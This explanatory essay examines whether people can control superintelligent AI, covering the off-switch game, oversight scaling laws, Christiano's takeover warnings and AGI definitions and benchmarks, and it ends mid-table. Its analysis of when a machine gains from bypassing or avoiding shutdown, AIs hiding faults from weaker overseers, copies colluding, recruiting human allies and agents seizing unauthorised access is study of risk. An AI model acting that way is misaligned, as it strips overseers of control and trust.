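Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014) to suggest that humanity's fate could depend on machines in the same way. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019) and asks whether people can keep their power and independence alongside much more intelligent machines.

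The comparison combines several separate claims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents his own version of the argument in a talk as a series of precise claims, so that listeners can see which ones they reject. A simple version has five premises:

1. AI systems can become much more capable than people at nearly everything, including science, strategy and persuasion.
2. Such systems would pursue goals, planning and acting over long periods.
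3. Their goals would differ in important ways from what people want.
4. They would resist correction and shutdown, since either would usually get in the way of their goals.
5. If they resisted, their greater ability would enable them to win.

If all five are true, people could not keep control of such systems.

Few researchers deny that machines can surpass people at some tasks, but they disagree about how broadly premise 1 holds. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from MIRI, gives the board game Go as an example. Within a year, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence about politics or war.

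Developers are deliberately making premise 2 true, because customers want agents that can finish long tasks. But an agent might pursue each task without having any goal that lasts beyond that task.

Premise 3 is more controversial. Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence would very likely have the wrong goals. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has a similar worry, based on current training methods. Christiano and Wiblin summarise three lectures he gave on the subject in Toronto in November 2026. He argues that training produces models that aim for high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and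 he hopes AI systems will help find a better one.

Resistance to shutdown (premise 4) doesn't follow from intelligence alone, because a system might have other goals that outweigh the advantage of staying on, as Thorstad points out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise deny that every capable AI must seek power.

The gorilla comparison mainly supports premise 5, but imperfectly. Gorillas never got to shape what people wanted, test people or decide which tools to give them. People also came to dominate gorillas through knowledge and tools built up over many generations, not through individual cleverness. For most of the time our species has existed, we had little power over the rest of nature. AI systems would not have to start from nothing, though, since they can learn from what people have already written.

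The number of premises also matters. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. At 95% each, the figure would be about 77%. The total chance of losing control could be higher, because people could also lose it through malicious use or growing dependence, even if some of the premises were false.

### The off-switch game

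Premise 4 would be false of a machine that had a reason to let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues describe such a machine in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The machine's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure whether a particular action would be good for her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the machine off.

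Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If she misjudges good and bad actions with the same probability *e*, the choices compare as follows.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
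| Wait for a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a person who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

Waiting for a person who never errs raises the average value from 4 to 8, because she stops the bad action and allows the good one. The machine therefore leaves the switch alone without being ordered to. If she errs with probability *e*, waiting is better only when 8 − 12*e* is greater than 4, which means *e* must be below one third. If the machine expects her to err more often than that, it does better by her own standards when it bypasses her.

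In this game, too much caution on her part can remove the machine's reason to defer, but carelessness alone can't. If she lets some or even all bad actions through but never blocks a good one, waiting is worth at least 4, so it is never worse than acting at once. If she stops every bad action but also blocks more than half of the good ones, the machine does better by acting at once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error, and proves that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

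A more capable machine would usually be more certain about its actions, so it would have less reason to wait. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9.7 on average, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. The machine stops deferring if she errs more than about 2% of the time. Few people make difficult decisions that reliably, and they would be even less reliable if they didn't understand the machine's proposals.

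The person may also know less than the machine, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). If she can't tell a good action from a bad one but the machine can, the machine can get the full average value of 8 by acting only when the action is good. Waiting for her decision adds nothing, however rational she is, unless the machine can tell her what it knows. In such games, a helpful machine's best policy can be to avoid shutdown.

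The off-switch game proves that an intelligent machine can in principle have a working off switch. But it assumes that the machine aims to serve the person's interests and treats her decision as evidence of them, which is much of what premise 3 denies. A machine confident in the wrong goal would learn nothing relevant to that goal from her attempt to switch it off. Developers also don't yet know how to give a language model the uncertainty the game requires.

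### The limits of proof

People might instead try to prove in advance that a system is harmless. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no general method for doing this can exist.

No program can examine every other program and always determine correctly whether it would ever harm people. If such a checker existed, it could also be used to determine whether any harmless calculation ever finishes. We could write a program that runs the calculation and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. That program would cause harm exactly when the calculation finishes, so checking it for harm would settle the question. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for every calculation.

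Alfonseca and colleagues connect this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strictly containing it would require people to simulate what it would do, which the researchers argue is impossible both in theory and in practice.

The proof rules out much less than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns a checker that has to judge every possible program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, and can refuse to run any program they have not verified. A cautious checker could output "safe" only when it found a proof and "not proven" otherwise. It would reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. For example, a firm could require its payment script to process a fixed list of 200 invoices once and pay at most £500 on each. Anyone can verify that this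 script finishes and never pays more than £100,000.

The halting problem also applies to ordinary software. No program can determine, for every possible piece of software, whether it will crash, but engineers can still verify the particular software in an aircraft. Computability theory therefore gives no special reason to think that greater intelligence makes a system impossible to control.

Verifying an AI agent is hard for more practical reasons. A large neural network has billions of weights that researchers poorly understand, and nobody has an exact definition of harm that a checker could use. An agent that writes new programs could also undo the guarantee, unless something checked each program before it ran. The firm could allow its agent to run only scripts that pass the cautious checker, but then the agent couldn't do much of the work that made it worth having.

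### When the overseer is weaker

Without a proof, people have to judge a system's work as it is done. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for ways of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early experiment in which people worked on difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it, so they could evidently use some of its knowledge while rejecting some of its mistakes. But the experiment did not test an assistant that makes mistakes on purpose, which could choose the ones its users were least likely to notice.

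*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between opponents of unequal ability. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result. An overseer should succeed 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating, about 24% of the time against one rated 200 points higher, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800.

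In the framework that Engels and colleagues use, a player's rating in an oversight game depends on its general ability. The rating stays flat while the player is too weak to do the task at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off at a ceiling once further ability no longer helps. A task with a low ceiling is therefore good for control, since a strong system has little advantage over a weaker overseer that has also reached the ceiling.

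The researchers tested the framework on a modified version of Nim, in which players take objects from piles, and then on four oversight games. Mafia is a party game about finding hidden enemies, Debate involves persuading a judge, Backdoor Code has the overseer look for a flaw hidden in a program, and Wargames simulates a conflict.

They also analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

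Splitting a large gap into small steps doesn't necessarily help, because every step has to succeed. If an overseer has no advantage beyond its rating, it will successfully oversee a system 400 points stronger about 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed only about 6% of the time. If the rules instead give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, perhaps because faults are easier to find than to hide, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps both succeed about 58% of the time, but four steps all succeed only about 52% of the time. Nested oversight therefore needs tasks that favour the overseer, and even then adding levels eventually lowers the chance of success.

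These success rates are far too low for a system that could do irreparable damage. But they come from a few games between language models, so applying them to superintelligence is an extrapolation. Real overseers might have better tools, such as ways to examine a model's internal activity, but they might also face an opponent that has studied those tools.

Companies may soon have to rely on AI overseers. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano predicts people will find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. They would then depend on AI systems to review other AI systems, which may be able to obscure what they are doing. The researcher behind Resolution, a new nonprofit, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong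 argument that they will. He expects a crucial change as models move beyond human intelligence, so success in controlling weaker models may be a poor guide to controlling stronger ones.

### Power is not the same as intelligence

An overseer might not need to match a system's intelligence if the system has little power. This is the central argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people should worry about how much power AI systems acquire. People owe most of their power to technology, and they can use AI to increase it.

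Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will greatly outperform people at everything. At some tasks, such as forecasting elections, chance limits how well anyone can do, and they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than teams of trained people. This directly challenges premise 1, although a system wouldn't need to forecast elections unusually well to break into computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think premise 5 fails because people decide how much authority a system gets. Before a company lets an AI system make important decisions, the system normally has to prove reliable on less important ones, and companies that skip this step risk accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. They therefore expect adoption in high-stakes work to be slow, which gives people time to find faults. They also expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work, as supervising machines did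 after the Industrial Revolution. They favour methods that engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on access.

Everyday institutions support the view that a supervisor can control an expert without being cleverer than the expert. A hospital director can't judge a brain surgeon's technique, and a minister usually knows less about bridges than the engineers who build them. Both still control these experts well enough by checking qualifications, asking for second opinions, recording results and holding people liable for negligence.

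But these methods rely on facts about people that may not hold for AI systems. Two surgeons have separate careers and often an incentive to point out each other's mistakes, while two copies of a model may make the same mistake or cooperate to hide it. A surgeon also fears losing her licence, and she performs only a few operations a day, so the hospital can notice a bad record before she has harmed thousands of patients. A company can restore some of these conditions by using models from different developers and limiting how fast agents act, though it would lose some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

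The Hugging Face attack is also an exception to the claim that people decide how much power AI systems get, because its agents gained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better limits on access would have stopped those agents, but that reply works only as long as people can build limits that the next generation of agents cannot break.

### Shutting down many fast systems

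The off-switch game has one machine, one person and one switch. BetaKit reports that in the November lectures, Christiano described a future with a vast number of systems and said it could be difficult to get the human support needed to shut them down. Judging by progress since 2018, he said, within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster.

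Speed alone would make a shutdown harder. If a government took two days to agree on a shutdown and carry it out, 1,000 agents each working 50 times as fast as a person could do 100,000 days of human work in that time, or about 270 years' worth. They could hack and write messages at this speed, but they would still have to wait for deliveries and human replies.

Christiano's main concern is political. He argues that an AI system trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary citizens might be unable to tell whether the danger came from the AI, from the government abusing AI, or from a technology company. The system would not need to defeat an army if it could keep enough people arguing about whether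 to shut it down.

Some of those people would have sensible reasons to refuse. Companies and countries that stopped using AI would be at a disadvantage to those that kept using it. Christiano also told Patel that a powerful model might leak or be stolen while its developer delayed using it for safety reasons. A rival could then use the same model, and shutting down the original would achieve much less.

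Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions that people make today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks this could happen within a few years. This would be much more extreme than anything in the July incidents, as he acknowledges. According to the summary of his lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, but the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over.

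Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest reply is that AI systems will not get so much access so quickly. Institutions usually take years to trust a new technology with important decisions, and most companies would need a reason to let agents control anything they could not take back. Christiano thinks the dangerous period could be too short for this caution to help. He described AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and according to Patel, he believes people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Slow adoption would protect people from widely used systems, but not from one that escaped before anyone had adopted it.

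A lot therefore depends on whether a small failure could grow beyond recovery. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, calls this a likely point of disagreement for many readers. Christiano believes people might struggle to recover from an incident like the one in July if it involved a far more capable model. thezvi takes the idea seriously but lists better possible outcomes. A system might reach its target score and then do nothing more, hold back because of the risks, or reveal what it was doing while people could still stop it.

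Sienicki and Sienicki describe the wider problem as a gap, G(*t*) = C_AI(*t*) − C_control(*t*), between what AI systems can do at time *t* and people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control, but that alone doesn't show that people have lost control, because they may have started with a large margin. Even a constant gap may already be dangerous. Nobody can calculate G, because neither quantity has an agreed measure.

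Christiano's case for how a shutdown could fail is persuasive if many systems work together and already have access to important infrastructure or the means to get it. It applies less to an isolated system, or to several systems whose goals conflict and which might report on one another. He proposes slowing down before a shutdown becomes necessary, by "not training bigger, smarter models" until companies and governments have the means to stop later. Such a pause requires agreement only among people, whereas a later shutdown might have to overcome systems working to prevent it.

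## What would count as human-level or superhuman intelligence?

Christiano's warnings concern AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. To tell whether such a system exists, researchers have to decide what to measure and which people to compare it with, and they have never agreed on either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do essentially any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001.

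### A score over every possible environment

Legg also helped write the most general definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter reviewed definitions from psychology and AI research and concluded that most of them share the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, including a person, and an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.

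In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent player will notice and change the guess.

Legg and Hutter add up an agent's performance in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

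| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |
| μ | One environment, such as the coin game |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
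| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 11 bits has half that weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, most people expect 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula also fits these four numbers and gives 58.

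The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns high rewards in only one fairly complex environment. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best of them, scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

However, nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find K(μ), we would have to rule out every program shorter than the best one we know. Some of those programs may run forever, and because of the halting problem, no general method can identify all of them. There are also infinitely many environments, so a practical test could only use a sample. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

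*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. Environments with a complexity above 100 bits contribute almost nothing to the score, though almost all environments are that complex. The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language changes an environment's complexity by no more than a fixed amount, which is small for reasonable languages. But a change of only 20 bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so Deep Blue would look much more intelligent if the language had a built-in command for chess.

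The formula also can't show whether a machine has passed human level, because nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter thought people might not do especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

### Skill and the ability to learn it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that great skill can be a misleading sign of intelligence. In people, playing chess well takes planning, memory and the ability to learn, so researchers once hoped that a machine would need general intelligence to become a chess champion. Deep Blue beat the world champion without most of those abilities.

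Developers can also produce skill with large amounts of training data. OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. Measuring it requires accounting for the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from those it had met before. Suppose two office agents start with the same knowledge and both learn to process 95% of invoices correctly, but one needs 50 examples and the other 50,000. They would score equally on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the first much more intelligent. The firm would see the difference when a supplier switched to an unfamiliar kind of invoice.

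Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all agents on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but can't survive on Venus, so human fitness is general only over a limited range of activities. Human thinking has similar limits, since people are good at puzzles about two-dimensional shapes but nearly helpless with four-dimensional ones. He concludes that researchers should measure AI against people on tasks that matter to people. His ARC-AGI puzzles apply this idea and are meant to require only knowledge that people probably have from birth, such as that objects don't suddenly vanish.

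Chollet's definition helps predict how a system will cope with something new, but it is less useful for judging what the system can already do. An agent that learned to break into networks from millions of examples can do as much damage to a familiar kind of network as one that learned from ten.

### Levels of AGI, superintelligence and profit

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, uses levels instead of a single threshold. It rates a system on its performance and on whether it is narrow or general. Level 0 means no AI. The last column of the table shows where AI stood in about 2024, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025).

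| Level | Performance required | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Leading language models |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

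A system can have different ratings for narrow and general ability. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the table in which the best language models are Competent at writing short essays and simple programs but only Emerging overall. In the same version, the Go program AlphaGo is a Virtuoso at its narrow task.

A general system has to reach the required standard on most tasks, but "most" is open to interpretation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to classifying systems as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

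Superintelligence lies at or beyond the top of the table. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) summarises Bostrom's definition as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that was slightly better than everyone at everything would reach Level 5, but its lead would be too small to make it superintelligent. A superintelligence could also fall short of Level 5, because Bostrom's definition allows it to do worse than people in a few areas. The definition doesn't fix a number for "greatly" or "virtually all", so people could accept it and still disagree about whether a particular system qualifies.

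Some definitions of AGI are economic. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also used a much cruder test, which defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can also be very profitable.

A system can also fail an economic test despite having the required ability. For example, a law might bar AI from signing off building plans even if AI checked them better than any engineer. This is why one of the six principles behind the Levels of AGI, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists them, is to judge a system by its potential rather than its deployment. Economic evidence is still useful because customers who pay for finished work notice failures that a short test can miss.

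### Ten domains scored out of 100

Psychologists had studied general intelligence for about a century before AI researchers began to argue about it, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the AI debate largely ignored their work. Psychologists found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they attribute to a general factor called *g*. This correlation makes it reasonable to estimate a person's ability from a fairly short test. A machine may be excellent at algebra but unable to remember a conversation, so testers have to check each of its abilities separately.

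Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their measure of it on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities according to which test scores rise and fall together. The measure covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system has to score all 100 to count as AGI.

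| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
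| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in a fixed time | 3 | 3 |
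| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, 13 of them from mathematics and reasoning and 10 from sight and hearing. It did not improve on either kind of long-term memory or on speed. Its scores were very uneven. It earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is a choice. If the three domains in which GPT-5 did best counted for half of the total, its score would rise from 57% to 68%. The 57% also doesn't mean that GPT-5 had 57% of a person's intelligence. The researchers warn that a model could score 90% overall but zero on storing long-term memories, which would leave it severely impaired by a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

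They also argue that developers use workarounds, or "capability contortions", to hide such weaknesses. For example, developers can include a long record of earlier work in the model's input each time, so that the model seems to remember it. This is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Connecting a model to a search engine similarly hides its unreliable recall of facts.

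The tests are in English and the list of abilities is incomplete. People have to judge many of the answers, so different graders may give different totals. The published scores stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Ten faculties compared with a sample of people

In a March 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that earlier proposals lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

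Testers would give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using questions that have never been public so that the system can't have trained on the answers. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and calculate what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results. A system below the median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample of people. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions. The framework is only a plan so far, because the profiles in the paper belong to invented systems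 and good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are mostly missing.

People and systems would have to work under the same conditions, including the same tools, but those conditions are hard to choose. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. But testing the model alone would reveal little about the product people use, which comes with tools and a harness. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, and accept that a better harness then makes the same model count as more intelligent.

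The two frameworks could therefore disagree about the same machine. Burnell and colleagues care about how well a system keeps track of information over time, not how it does so. An office agent that looked up last month's instructions in its own notes could do well on their memory tests, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues might treat the notes as a workaround. The notes are good enough for the firm if the agent reliably finds the right one. They are less useful if the agent needs a skill that comes from practice, such as sensing when a supplier is about to raise its prices.

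### When the average and the weakest faculty disagree

Suppose a system ranks at the 99th percentile on eight faculties, the 60th on another and the 20th on the last. Its mean percentile is (8 × 99 + 60 + 20) / 10, or about 87, which is far above the median person. But if the standard is to beat the median on every faculty, the system fails, because 80% of people do better on its weakest one.

The mean depends on whether we average percentiles or the underlying abilities. If each ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 98th percentile to the 99th takes about as much improvement as moving from the 50th to the 60th. Averaging the abilities puts the system at about the 96th percentile. If the rule is to beat the median on most faculties, the system passes, because it does so on nine out of ten.

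*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies the strict rule that a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of tests. Its score for each family is its worst result in that family. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason for such strictness by comparing a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part.

Most people would fail the strict rule, however. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the share is higher, but it is still less than half unless the same people are in the top half on every faculty. A system that passed would therefore have more even abilities than most of the people it was compared with.

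Which rule is better depends on what people want to know. A company that wants a system to replace any employee needs the strict rule, because some job will depend on the weak faculty. For a single job, only the faculties that job uses matter. A system weak in social cognition may still reconcile accounts very well, but one weak in learning will repeat the same error every month until somebody changes the software.

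### A typical adult, the best expert or an organisation

Which people a system is compared with affects the result as much as the choice of rule. Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues use a broad sample of people. A program that translates Finnish as well as the median professional translator is at the 50th percentile among people with the skill, but above nearly every adult in the world, since most adults know no Finnish.

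A broad sample is also too weak a standard for superhuman ability. In a country with 50 million adults, a system at the 99th percentile would still be worse than 500,000 of them. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a single top score is hard to estimate. To test whether a system surpasses the best experts, testers have to recruit those experts separately for each field.

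Breadth also complicates the comparison. No one is both a leading heart specialist and a leading tax lawyer, so a system slightly worse than the best person in every field could have broader expertise than any individual has ever had. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by using one well-educated person as their standard, and they explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all such people.

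A system that outperformed every individual might still be less capable than a good research institute, because people rarely do their hardest work alone. A large company can design an aircraft, which no single engineer could do, and Chollet notes that people working together can solve problems that none of them could solve separately. A fair comparison would set the institute against many copies of a model, since developers can run thousands. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents shared a message board.

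When judging whether an AI system can be controlled, the most relevant comparison is with organisations, not a median adult. A system that tried to escape would face its developer's staff, their tools, outside security teams and the police. It could be more intelligent than each of those people and still fail to escape.

### Does bodily skill count?

According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues think physical ability would make a system more general but is not required for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or motors. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot as part of generation, but do not discuss touch and smell in detail.

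A person who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent, which is the argument for leaving physical ability out of the definition. But much of manual skill depends on the brain. Someone threading a needle is judging distances and constantly correcting small errors, and a machine with excellent motors would still need to do this.

An economic definition that covers most jobs has to include physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A system could meet their definition of AGI without being able to repair a tap. A prediction that AGI will replace all workers therefore also needs evidence that capable robots will arrive.

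### Has AGI already arrived?

In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) observes that critics largely agreed with the team about what the model did but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. OpenAI went further in September 2026, launching GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios).

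Aguilera Briones tests a typical version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds only under definitions based on task performance, not under the Levels of AGI, the ten-domain score or Chollet's measure of learning. It can't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing workers. Some sceptics reject the question because they think "AGI" is too imprecise for a yes or no answer.

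The typical claim also compares AI with a demanding standard, the "well-educated adult", but only on "many tasks". The standard comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who require a system to match such a person in all ten domains. "Many tasks" is a far easier requirement to meet. A pocket calculator, for example, beats well-educated adults at many kinds of arithmetic.

Supporters of the claim can reply that no person is good at everything either, and that critics keep adding requirements as systems meet the old ones. The first reply is a fair objection to the strict rule. It is less convincing against the finding on memory, because nearly every healthy adult can remember yesterday's conversation, and GPT-5 scored zero for abilities of this kind. The second reply is partly right, but a fixed list of domains with published scores is a good way to keep the requirements from changing.

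The test by Aguilera Briones is also limited, because one person chose the definitions and scored them, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra existed. Its result for GPT-5 can't refute a claim about a model released a year later. To support the claim that Astra is AGI, OpenAI would need to name a definition and publish the model's full profile, including its weakest areas.

Whoever sets the definition also decides when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, which may affect the company's value, its contracts and how governments regulate it. Aguilera Briones points out that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether the term "AGI" is useful, while the company continues to raise money on the promise of building it. A definition isn't necessarily wrong because it comes from a company that benefits from it, but Aguilera Briones recommends recording who wrote the definition,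 who benefits from it, who checks the result and who may change it.

Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence about AI systems will end the dispute, because the definitions reflect different values. That is probably true of systems with very uneven abilities. The dispute would matter much less for a system that outperformed every person and organisation at all kinds of work and learned new skills faster than they did, because it would meet nearly all the definitions.

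Decisions about controlling AI don't have to wait for agreement on what counts as human-level intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that can carry out complex cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and systems that can acquire resources and keep themselves running indefinitely.

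## How do current systems compare with people on tests?

People need test results to apply any definition of human-level intelligence. Most results come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose the firm with the office agent wants a benchmark for invoice processing. It collects 100 invoices, decides on the correct entry for each, and keeps them secret so no developer can train a model on them. It also chooses a harness for the agent. The agent's score is the percentage of invoices it enters correctly. To get a human baseline, the firm gives the same invoices to a group of bookkeepers.

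Each of these choices affects the result, and so does luck. An agent that enters 80% of such invoices correctly in the long run will usually score between 72% and 88% on a test of 100.

### Four benchmarks and how quickly models caught up

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, created ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 as successors to his original puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-written questions from many academic subjects.

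| Benchmark | Best score around launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
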